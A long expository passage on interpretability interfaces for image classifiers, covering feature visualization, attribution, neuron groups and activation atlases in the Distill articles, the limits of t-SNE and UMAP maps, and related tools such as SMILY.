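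Researchers have more often studied how well people control a model while they are using its sliders. In *GANSlider* (2022), 138 people tried to reproduce images with between one and ten sliders, each tied to one latent variable. Control could become difficult even within that range. Small preview pictures on the sliders helped people act more purposefully, but people still did not always understand what a variable meant. This supports Carter and Nielsen's decision to give users a few named directions instead of all 40 latent variables. In *LatentGandr* (2026), several participants said that sliders were harder to interpret when one slider changed several features at once, a problem the smile vector also has. An operation whose effect varies slightly each time is also likely to be hard to learn to think with.

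### How Carter and Nielsen wanted others to judge the work

Carter and Nielsen knew that their project did not meet the usual measures of progress in AI, such as beating a benchmark or a human champion. They proposed judging a system by whether it helps people think and create in new ways, a criterion that was subjective and hard to measure. They were not sure where someone doing such work should publish or which community would judge it. They expected a community to form within a few years, with its own workshops and with standards taken partly from art, design, music and mathematics. They also thought the aim of helping people think and create would survive even if machines outperformed people at most intellectual tasks, since people still enjoy and benefit from learning chess.

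Carter and Nielsen named some longer-term tests that an outsider could apply. The main one was whether the work would lead to tools that creators used widely. They also asked whether artists would use these tools to develop remarkable new styles, and whether scientists in other fields would use them to reach an understanding not otherwise possible.

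## How did "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" turn research methods into an interface?

The font tool applied a rule about the letter "A" without showing anyone the rule. Three months later, on March 6, 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues published another Distill article, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability," which tried to show on screen what a network had learned. Carter was one of its seven authors. Its reference list opens with Nielsen's essay on MacPaint and Olah's post comparing networks to telescopes.

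"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" treated methods for examining neural networks as parts that fit together. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought that machine learning researchers had powerful methods but studied each one separately and gave little thought to displaying the results. In their view, interface designers had built richer displays without yet engaging deeply with those methods. In one of the paper's main examples, they ran a photograph of a puppy and a kitten through GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and readers could explore which parts of the network pushed its answer toward "Labrador retriever" and which toward "tiger cat."

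### Drawing what excites a neuron

Most of the displays rely on feature visualization, which makes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts with an image of random noise. For every pixel, a program computes how much the neuron's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program brightens the pixels where this would raise the activation and darkens those where it would lower it. It then runs the new image through the same, unchanged network and repeats the process, 2,560 times for most of the pictures in the article.

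The target can also be a whole layer or a class such as "Labrador retriever." For a class, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by raising its raw score than by raising the probability that the network then computes from all the classes' scores. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which doesn't require the image to look more like a Labrador.

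One could instead look for the photographs that activate the neuron most, but photographs contain things that tend to occur together. If a neuron's top photographs all showed dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to either the dogs or the grass. Building the image from noise helps separate the two. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives an example from an image generator, using a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as a combination of a few learned features. The photographs that activated this feature varied so much that they had no apparent theme, but the optimized images consistently had diagonal compositions.

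Without further restrictions, the search produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but don't occur in real life. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand the patterns, but thought an important cause was the steps where the network shrinks its grid of activations. Those steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the calculated changes.

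Researchers restrict the search in several ways. Some blur the image at each step or penalize differences between neighboring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate and resize the image at random, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, then resized it by up to 5 percent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. A stricter method searches only among images a generative model can produce, much as the shoe tool did. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the generative model.

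Their own largest technical contribution was to change how the program describes the image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adjusts the strengths of many overlapping waves, some broad and some fine. It scales the waves so that the fine ones don't dominate, and removes the usual correlations between colors. The pictures looked much better and developed faster. The authors could not say whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different pictures. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a later technique called MaCo fixes the strength of each wave at the average for real photographs and changes only how the waves line up. This made the method usable on the largest vision models.

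A legible picture can still mislead. One showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested a neuron for the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several pictures together and rewarded the program for making them different from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. (Other neurons responded to odd mixtures, such as cats, foxes and cars, which became a central problem in later work.)

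The pictures are also exaggerations. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to images. For a region that responds to faces, the method produced an image with face-like features, and the predicted response to it was about four times as high as the response to an ordinary photograph of a face. A feature visualization therefore shows what produces an extreme response in a neuron, which may not look much like what the neuron usually responds to.

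### Slicing the cube

GoogLeNet processes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. More than halfway through the network, at the layer that "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" calls mixed4d, the photograph has become a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 528 activations at each. The same 528 detectors, known as channels, run at every position. The grid size and number of activations come from the list of layers in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced the network.

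Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture such a layer as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the photograph and the third for the channels. Mixed4d has 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 cells, and each cell is one neuron, or one detector at one position. A column through the cube holds the activations of all the detectors at one position, and a flat slice holds the activations of one detector across the whole photograph.

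The semantic dictionary makes a column readable by pairing each activation with a feature visualization of its neuron and putting the strongest activations first. When a reader points at the puppy's ear, pictures of floppy ears and fur appear, with bars showing how strongly each detector responded. The authors released their code as a software library called Lucid. Its version of the dictionary shows the top four channels at each position. Lucid includes ready-made pictures for every channel in GoogLeNet's main layers, because drawing them takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

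Google Research's announcement of the article illustrated the improvement with two descriptions of a neuron's activity. "Neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert, but a non-expert can understand "the floppy ear detector fired." The second description is reliable only if the picture of what the neuron detects is accurate and the neuron responds to much the same thing in other photographs. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" discusses both conditions near its end.

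The semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. To show the whole photograph, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" draws one picture for each position, based on the combination of all the activations there. This is possible because feature visualization works for combinations of neurons as well as for single ones. In the 2017 article, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron had produced a black-and-white mosaic. For mixed4d, the pictures form a 14 by 14 grid that roughly follows the arrangement of the original scene, with each picture scaled by the overall strength of the activations at its position. Grids for successive layers show the progression from edges to ears, snouts and heads.

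These grids look smooth partly because of how the program draws them. Lucid's *Activation Grids*, a page of code and explanation, notes that when the program draws each position independently, one dog snout may face left and the next one right. In the improved version, positions with similar activations share part of their image. Each position can still get any picture, but the program finds matching pictures more easily. The agreement between neighboring pictures therefore can't be taken as a separate finding about the network.

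### Why the authors labeled neurons with pictures

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" labels neurons with images rather than phrases such as "floppy ear" because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. A single phrase would hide those differences. People also recognize some sights that they have no good name for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. And a network might learn distinctions that no person has ever made, for which there would be no words. For a network that processes sound, the paper suggests using audio clips as labels.

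This argument resembles Carter and Nielsen's view that a new representation ought to look strange at first. If every label had to be an existing English phrase, the display could show only ideas that its users already had. Recent technical work also supports the claim that words lose detail. Some newer methods keep feature visualizations realistic by using an image generator with a written prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that converting an image to a prompt inevitably loses information.

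"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" doesn't mention that words are easier to check than pictures. Someone can check the label "floppy ear" against a thousand photographs, but two people can look at the same swirl of fur, reach different conclusions and never find out that they disagree. The article needed words too, and refers to "floppy ear" detectors throughout. Other researchers later ran experiments to test whether the pictures tell people what a neuron does.

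### How much did the floppy ears matter?

The dictionary and the grids show which detectors responded, but not whether those responses affected the answer. A detector for grass might be highly active in a photograph of a dog on a lawn but hardly change the score for "Labrador retriever." Estimating how much each part contributed to a result is called attribution.

The authors used a simple formula. If *a* is a neuron's activation and *y* is the network's score for "Labrador retriever," then

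contribution ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the score changes as the activation rises. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 5, and each additional unit would raise the score by 0.2. Its contribution is then 5 × 0.2 = 1. If a whisker neuron has an activation of 2 and each additional unit would lower the score by 0.3, its contribution is 2 × −0.3 = −0.6. The contribution of a group of neurons is the sum of their individual contributions.

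Most people who used attribution at the time displayed it as a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels of the image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbors, and that its value changes with brightness even when the scene stays the same. They also objected that a saliency map shows only one class at a time and doesn't let the user ask about a particular spot.

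"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" measured how much the things detected in the hidden layers, such as a floppy ear, contributed to a classification, rather than how much individual pixels did. For each position in the layer mixed4d, it added up the contributions of all 528 channels. It repeated this for all 1,000 classes and compressed the results into one map laid over the grid of pictures. When a reader points at a position, a legend lists the classes that position supports most.

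"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also applies the formula between hidden layers. When a reader points at a position in one layer, saliency maps on the other layers show which earlier positions contributed to it and which later ones it influenced. According to the paper, thinking carefully about the interface led to this generalization of attribution. As with Goh's diagram of momentum, building a display advanced the thinking of people who were already experts.

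The raw spatial maps were noisy because GoogLeNet repeatedly shrinks its grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighborhood, which sends the entire gradient to that one position. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" divided the gradient among the neighbors in proportion to their activations and canceled out the remaining checkerboard pattern. A note in the paper explains these adjustments, but they mean that the maps don't show the network's exact gradient.

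Each position combines many detectors. If one channel adds 3 to the Labrador score and another subtracts 3 at the same position, the total is zero and the map makes that position look unimportant. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" therefore also adds up each channel's contributions across all 196 positions. Been Kim and colleagues were doing something similar at about the same time, using combinations of channels learned from examples.

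In the resulting display, a reader can compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" and see pictures of the channels that contributed to each. One of the channels supporting the Labrador is for floppy ears. Pointing at it brings up a heatmap of where in the photograph it was active, and the legend lists the other classes it supports. (Google Research's announcement mentions "beagle" as one class that a floppy ear makes more likely.) Clicking on the channel leads to the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later ones it supported most, so the reader can trace ears back to the simpler shapes that make them up.

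This gives people a new way to investigate why a network chose an answer, but the process is slow. The authors estimated that checking all the channels with slight effects would take hours. Adding up contributions by position also hides which channels were involved, and adding them up by channel hides where each one was active.

### Six groups instead of 103,488 numbers

Many neurons in a layer are active together. For example, detectors for fur and snouts are often active near where the ear detectors respond. Large parts of the cube are also almost inactive. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses these patterns to divide the cube into a few groups with a technique called non-negative matrix factorization.

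The first step is to flatten the cube into a table with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. The program then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

A(*p*, *c*) ≈ S(*p*, 1) × C(1, *c*) + … + S(*p*, 6) × C(6, *c*)

Here A(*p*, *c*) is the activation of channel *c* at position *p*. S records how strongly each of the six groups is present at each position, and C records the mix of channels that makes up each group. S contains 196 × 6 = 1,176 numbers and C contains 6 × 528 = 3,168, for a total of 4,344, about one twenty-fourth of the original 103,488. The screen shows six pictures, one for each group, and a map of where each group occurs, so the user doesn't have to read the numbers.

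Suppose one group combines 2 parts floppy ear with 1 part snout. At a position where the group has a strength of 3, it contributes 6 to the ear activation and 3 to the snout activation. The program chooses the proportions and strengths to minimize the squared errors, and none of them may be negative, so no group can cancel part of another. This restriction suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never below zero. It makes the approximation less efficient, but "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" reports, from experience and without measurements, that it gave groups that seemed more independent and meaningful.

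Lucid's page on neuron groups applies the method to the photograph of the puppy and kitten, then uses the attribution formula on each of the six groups, listed from left to right across the photograph. The two leftmost groups each add about 3.75 to the Labrador score, while the rightmost subtracts 2.12. For "tiger cat," the two leftmost groups subtract 0.51 and 0.31, and the two rightmost add 1.18 and 0.77. Another group lowers both scores. The six groups total about 4.4 for the Labrador and −0.2 for the tiger cat. They are far quicker to read than a list of 528 channels, and they also show where in the photograph the evidence came from.

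Grouping channels makes the explanation shorter but loses detail. Within a group, the channels always keep the same proportions. If the ear detector is stronger than the snout detector at one position and weaker at another, a single group cannot reproduce both. Six groups capture the main patterns and lose the small departures from them, even if one of those departures affected the answer. A weakly active neuron with a large gradient can matter greatly, but a factorization that aims only to reproduce the activations may leave it out. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" pointed out that one could instead choose groups that best reproduce the gradients or the attributions. Using gradients would emphasize what could change the network's behavior, and using attributions would emphasize what caused its present behavior.

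The user also chooses the number of groups. Lucid uses six for the puppy and kitten and five for a photograph of flowers.

The most serious limitation of this display as a tool for thinking may be that each photograph needs its own groups. Layers in Photoshop work the same way in every file, but a user who has learned what the display's second group means in one photograph has to start again with the next. Channels are harder to read in bulk, but each one remains the same detector from one photograph to another. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" expresses the hope that other researchers' work on directions that keep their meaning across many images will help.

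Groups in different layers are also hard to fit together. The researchers wanted groups of simple parts in early layers to combine naturally into groups of larger parts in later layers, so they split each activation in the earlier layer according to its attribution to the later groups, then factorized the result. Ian Johnson built a flow diagram to show these connections. The researchers were not confident they had found the best definition of a good fit.

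### A grammar for combining the parts

The displays in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" share components, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues tried to describe all the possible combinations with a grammar. A designer chooses what content to show, such as activations or attributions, and whether to present it with feature visualizations or an ordinary chart or heatmap. The designer also chooses which layers to include and how to divide them into units. Other operations can filter the units or carry information from one layer to another.

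| Display | Content | Presentation | Layers | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saliency map | Attribution to one class | Heatmap | Input | Pixels |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualizations and bars | One hidden layer | Neurons |
| Activation grid | Activations | Feature visualizations | One or more hidden layers | Positions |
| Labrador and tiger cat comparison | Attribution to two classes, with activations on pointing | Feature visualizations and heatmap | mixed4d and output | Channels |
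| Neuron groups | Activations | Feature visualizations and colored map | One or more hidden layers | Groups from factorization |

The grammar helps designers find combinations that nobody has built. For example, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had developed a way to estimate how much individual training examples influence a network's answer. If a designer treats the training examples as another layer, the same method could show which photographs led the network to develop its floppy-ear detectors, or which ones caused those detectors to count toward "Labrador retriever." The paper also described possible displays for comparing networks and for giving a network feedback on its reasoning, which others later pursued.

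But the grammar doesn't identify which of these displays people would understand. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" says the grammar would help designers judge whether an interface met its goals. The paper reports no tests in which users tried to answer questions with different displays, so that judgment still depended on the designer.

Other researchers could easily try the methods themselves. Lucid, a software library written mainly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, came with pages of live code that reproduced the article's displays in a web browser, with nothing to install. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" warned that GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons its authors didn't know, and that groups of neurons might work better than single ones in other networks. The library's user guide, *Lucid*, describes it as research code maintained by volunteers,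 with no support for version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google software it runs on. The library is no longer maintained, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists it as archived, with its last changes in February 2023.

### When the credits don't add up

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" describes its interfaces as "speculative" and ends with a section on whether people should trust them. According to that section, a neuron may not mean the same thing in every photograph, and probably none of the attribution methods then available was quite right.

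The function *f* = *xy* shows why. When *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, the output is 6. The output rises by 3 for each unit of *x*, so *x* gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. It rises by 2 for each unit of *y*, so *y* also gets 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12, twice the actual output. Each 6 is defensible on its own, because setting either input to zero would remove the entire output, but the two are not shares of a total.

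Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, analyze a similar function, *x* + *xy*². With the same inputs, the output is 2 + 18 = 20. The formula credits *x* with 20 and *y* with 36, for a total of 56. The ranking is also doubtful, since *y* gets more credit than *x* even though *y* has no effect when *x* is 0.

The formula can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula gives the input no credit, even though it alone produced the output. Similarly, a floppy ear could be such strong evidence that a little more of it would make no difference, and it would disappear from the display.

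Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input such as a black image and moves gradually to the real one, adding up each input's contributions. The credits then always sum to the change in output. Suppose *f* = *xy* and the output is 6. Raising both inputs from zero together in a straight line gives 3 to each. But if *x* rises first, it gets no credit, because the output stays at zero while *y* is zero. When *y* then rises, it gets all 6. Reversing the order gives all 6 to *x*. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" refers to this effect when it says that attribution can be "path-dependent."

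Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. That is a good reason to choose it as a convention, but it doesn't show that the straight line divides credit correctly. There may be no correct division when two inputs produce something only in combination. Yan, who helped develop integrated gradients, was one of the reviewers of "The Building Blocks of Interpretability."

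Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues replied that the problem is much smaller between neighboring layers, where one layer is an almost linear function of the previous one. In a linear function, the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. For *f* = 4*x* + 5*y* with the same inputs, the formula attributes 8 to *x* and 15 to *y*, which add up to the output of 23 whatever path one takes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) confirms that for linear functions, any method that meets a few standard requirements gives this answer.

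The reply is correct but incomplete, because "almost linear" leaves out some complications in GoogLeNet. The network sets negative values to zero, so a strong enough change can switch a neuron on or off. Each of its main blocks, including mixed4d, also contains two layers of calculation rather than one. More importantly, the comparison of the Labrador and the tiger cat runs from mixed4d to the final output, with three more blocks in between. For distances like this, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" cites only experience, in which attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to pixels. The paper takes the view that path-dependence does not dominate the results, and suggests that an interface could show users how large it is.

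Newer methods come close to that suggestion. Baniecki and colleagues separate what an input contributes alone from what it contributes in combination with others. For *x* + *xy*², their method attributes 2 to *x* alone and the remaining 18 to the interaction. A display based on this method could show that a floppy ear mattered only because there was a snout beside it.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also described its choice of attribution method as unimportant, since a designer could substitute a better one later. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. It proves that a large class of methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network will behave. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly to answer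 it. For the puppy, that could mean setting the floppy-ear channel to zero and measuring how far the Labrador score falls, a test the Distill article does not report.

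## How does an activation atlas work, and what did it reveal?

The displays in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" explain one photograph at a time, and each photograph needs its own set of groups. A year later, on March 6, 2019, Carter, Schubert, Johnson, Olah and Zan Armstrong published the activation atlas, a way to survey a whole layer of InceptionV1 across a million photographs. The atlas looks like a map made of small pictures. Each picture stands for a combination of activations that is common in the layer, and similar combinations lie near each other.

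A catalog of single neurons reveals less than an atlas about what a network can represent. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares using such a catalog to studying English through its 26 letters. Every word is made of letters, but a list of common words shows far more about what people can express in English. Karpathy had earlier arranged photographs on a plane by their activations, which showed which photographs the network represented similarly but left viewers to guess what they had in common. The atlas replaces the photographs with feature visualizations, which show the common pattern directly.

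### From a million photographs to a map

To make an atlas, Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network. The middle layer mixed4c represents each image as a grid of positions, with 512 activations at each position. They kept the activations from one random position per image, avoiding the edges, where the image border distorts the results. This gave them a million lists of 512 numbers.

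A program called UMAP then placed each list as a dot on a plane, with similar lists close together. A million dots are too many to read, so Carter and colleagues drew a grid over the plane and averaged the lists in each cell. They generated an image for each average by feature visualization, and could draw a cell larger if more dots fell in it. They labeled each cell with the class it supported most, using the attribution formula from the year before. The process took from several minutes to several hours, and 100,000 activations were often sufficient.

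UMAP is a newer relative of t-SNE, which Olah had used for his map of Wikipedia. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE works. For each point, the program divides a total of 100 percent among all the other points, giving a point at distance *d* a share in proportion to

exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

If three other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 and σ is 1, the nearest gets a share of about 81 percent, the next 18 percent and the farthest 1 percent. The program chooses σ separately for each point, with smaller values in crowded areas. It then puts the dots on the plane, calculates similar shares from their distances there, and moves the dots until the two sets of shares match as closely as it can get them. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, pulls linked dots together and pushes other dots apart. Both methods mainly keep close neighbors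 close and do little to preserve the distances between distant groups.

### Drawing an average

To draw a cell, the program needs an image that produces activations like the cell's average. Feature visualization normally maximizes the dot product, which multiplies each activation by its target and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues instead maximized

(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

Here *v* is the average and *h* is the list of activations the image produces. The formula equals the dot product of *h* and *v* multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the activations in *h* have the same proportions as those in *v*, and it falls as the proportions diverge.

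Suppose the average contains equal parts of fur and snout, or (1, 1). An image that activates fur at 10 and snout at 0 has a dot product of 10, while one that activates both at 4 has a dot product of only 8, so the plain method ranks the image with no snout higher. The cosine is about 0.71 for that image and 1 for the other. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), an early reuse of the method, multiplies the dot product by the fourth power of the cosine, which would cut the first score to 2.5 and leave the second at 8. The angle matters because a cell stands for a particular mixture, and without the correction, one easily activated neuron could dominate the picture. Carter and colleagues also got better pictures by rescaling the activations so that no direction varied much more than the others, though they did not fully understand why this helped.

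### What the maps show

The top left of the mixed4c atlas shows generic mammal heads, with eyes, fur and noses but few recognizable species. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground with no animals. The ground changes from sand and rock to beaches and open water. The other side of the map shows many kinds of text, with people above them. Round fruit, sorted mostly by color, lies between the people and the animals.

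The labels show that the network treats an animal's surroundings as evidence for the animal, since cells that contain only water support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore." Lakes and oceans are not yet distinct, and "hippopotamus" appears among the sea creatures. The atlas has a large region for people, although few ImageNet classes identify them. The cells there support things that people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "flute." Skin color hardly varies in those pictures, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

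Other layers look quite different. In the early layer mixed3b, the cells that support "cabbage" contain vague textures. In mixed4c they contain leaves that could belong to almost any plant, and in mixed5b, the last layer before the answer, the leaves curl into balls. Some concepts also combine in later layers. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate and both support the class "sandbar," while in mixed5b a single picture contains both.

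"Fireboat" is the clearest example of assembly from parts. When Carter and colleagues faded out every cell of mixed4d that contributed little to this class, mainly windows, cranes and water remained. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat." The background separated the two classes, with water for the boat and buildings for the streetcar. Carter and colleagues said they had cherry-picked this example, but readers could look up other classes in the interactive version.

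A different display maps only the layer's activations that matter for one class. For "red fox," Google's announcement of the article describes pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow. The "artichoke" map includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms. These maps are easy to understand, and some contained things that did not belong to the class.

### A baseball on a whale

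Carter and colleagues compared pairs of similar classes by placing the activations that favored one class on the left and those that favored the other on the right. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver," the scuba diver side showed something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive." The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark," the shark side showed something like a baseball, whose red stitching resembles a shark's white teeth and pink gums.

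To test this, Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark." When they made the baseball bigger, the top answer became "baseball."

Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of photographs. The rate rose to about 50% when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pasted pictures weren't working merely by covering part of the whale.

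Noodles were one of the weaker patches. The atlas associated them with "wok" rather than "frying pan," but pasting them onto a frying pan lowered the original score less. Carter and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the noodle pictures lay near the middle of the comparison, where the difference between the two classes was small. They suspected the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks.

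Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a network, work far more reliably. In WIRED's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019), Olah agreed that saboteurs had easier methods, but he was excited that a person could learn enough about the inside of a network to trick it. He also mentioned a common worry in interpretability research, that "maybe you're fooling yourself." The patches people designed from the atlas partly answer that worry, because someone looked at the display, predicted what the network would do with a photograph it had never processed, and was right more often than chance would explain.

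The figure of 2 in 5 is weak evidence of how often people read an atlas correctly. It describes ten patches that the researchers had picked, and they cautioned that many comparisons suggested no patch and that some of the pictures had no effect. They tested only one network and didn't ask people to invent patches without the atlas. Someone might well have thought of noodles for a wok without it, though it is hard to imagine anyone trying a baseball on a whale. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming who was not involved, told WIRED that the atlas was a useful step forward but of somewhat limited utility for now.

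Two years later, some of the same researchers applied the same approach to CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many of CLIP's neurons respond both to a thing and to written words about it. One neuron for waste containers also responded to the word "trash." When the researchers wrote "trash" across photographs of other things, a classifier built on CLIP labeled them "waste container" 95 percent of the time. Adding "meow" produced the label "Siamese cat" 46 percent of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the baseball, because the networks and the patches differ. But here too, the researchers got the idea from looking at the parts of a network.

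### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas covers only what appears in its sample of images. If none of them shows a violin, the atlas will have no violins, even if the network can recognize one. Carter and colleagues sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned. Studying how it behaves on hospital scans would require a sample of scans.

The atlas also doesn't show how its parts combine. A layer's activations are different mixtures of a few hundred neurons, and the atlas displays the mixtures that occurred but not the neurons that make them up. A user who sees a furry snout and a patch of water therefore can't work out what a wet snout would look like. Carter and colleagues admitted that atlases "don't really support us thinking about novel combinations of directions." This is a serious defect in a tool for thought, because people can combine words or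 Photoshop layers in ways that nobody has tried before.

Positions in one atlas don't correspond to positions in another. The program lays out each layer separately, so dog heads may be in the top left of one map and the bottom right of the next. Atlases of two versions of a network don't line up either, so an engineer who retrains a model can't tell what changed by comparing its old and new atlases. For this reason, Carter and colleagues judged atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

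UMAP and t-SNE can also produce different maps of the same data, as can one method with different settings. Large grid cells can hide a rare pattern by averaging it with more common ones. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with standard clustering methods instead, which guarantee that each average is close to real activations, unlike a grid over a flattened map. But they thought the resulting pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that people could zoom into without everything moving around.

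### How far can a reader trust the layout?

Since 2019, researchers have learned a lot about what these maps distort. The three neighbors from the t-SNE example, with squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, show one of the problems. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the points are almost equally far away. But every exponential shrinks by the same factor, so the shares are still 81, 18 and 1 percent. Because t-SNE works only from the shares, it draws the same map.

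Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any map with well-separated clusters could have come from data with almost no separation. They built such a dataset to imitate a real set of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original map. They also proved that t-SNE cannot place one point far away from all the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. In one experiment, adding a single point made two clear clusters disappear from the map.

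Biologists use UMAP and t-SNE to map cells by the activity of their genes, and they have argued about whether such maps mean anything. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, forced cells into the outline of an elephant and found that this arrangement preserved the distances between them about as well as UMAP or t-SNE did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed that the maps don't preserve distances but argued that this was the wrong test. Using other measures, they showed that the maps keep information about which cells are neighbors and which belong to the same type. Neither paper gives any reason to trust the gaps between groups.

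Rerunning the program is not a sufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes some datasets whose clusters change between runs, and others whose maps stay extremely stable even though the pattern is only noise.

These findings affect some claims about atlases more than others. The program generates each picture from activations in the original 512 dimensions, so the presence of a sandbar in mixed5b doesn't depend on where its cell lies. The patch experiment tested the baseball directly. The shape of the map is much weaker evidence. Carter and colleagues described how a vague "mammalian" area in mixed4a developed into distinct "peninsulas" in later layers, but the method could exaggerate or hide that kind of separation. Measuring the separation in the original activations would test this.

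They also traced paths across the atlas, from one piece of fruit to many, from one person to a crowd, and from water over a beach to rocky cliffs. They warned that they had drawn these afterward on the flat map and didn't know what route the paths took through the original space. The warning was sound, since *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists paths that don't exist in the data among the known faults of UMAP and t-SNE.

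*TopoAct* (2019) offered an alternative within the year. It grouped the activations from 300,000 images into clusters and drew them as a network of linked nodes, alongside the t-SNE and UMAP maps. A link means that two clusters share members, so the reader doesn't have to judge from distance whether they are related.

### Searching without words

Carter and colleagues thought of an atlas as a machine-learned alphabet for images, and proposed three ways to use it. An artist might paint with concepts, such as "tree", instead of colors. Someone searching a large collection might point to a part of the atlas instead of describing the image in words. An atlas of an unfamiliar collection might summarize its contents, as a histogram summarizes a column of numbers.

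The argument for searching without words was that language is poor at specifying visual detail. "Tree" is a good search term, but a particular pattern of bark is hard to describe. Pathologists have this problem when they look for past cases that resemble a tissue sample. One pathologist wanted to point at a gland in the picture and say "that's the thing!"

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built a search tool for pathologists called SMILY, described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. The paper first appeared in February 2019, a month before the atlas, so the two were parallel efforts. A network turns each image into 128 numbers, and the program finds the images with the most similar numbers. The pathologist can refine the search by cropping to one region or by choosing a few results as examples, whose numbers the program averages for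 a new search. Sliders for concepts such as fused glands move the search in directions learned from marked examples, much as the font tool's slider made a letter bolder.

In two evaluations, pathologists found more useful images with these controls than with an ordinary search interface. They also trusted the system more, and their diagnoses were no less accurate. Some also changed their searches to find out what the algorithm was responding to and whether a mistake came from the algorithm or from them. These evaluations are better evidence of usefulness than Carter and colleagues had for the atlas. SMILY has no map; the pathologists started from an image and moved through the network's representation from there.

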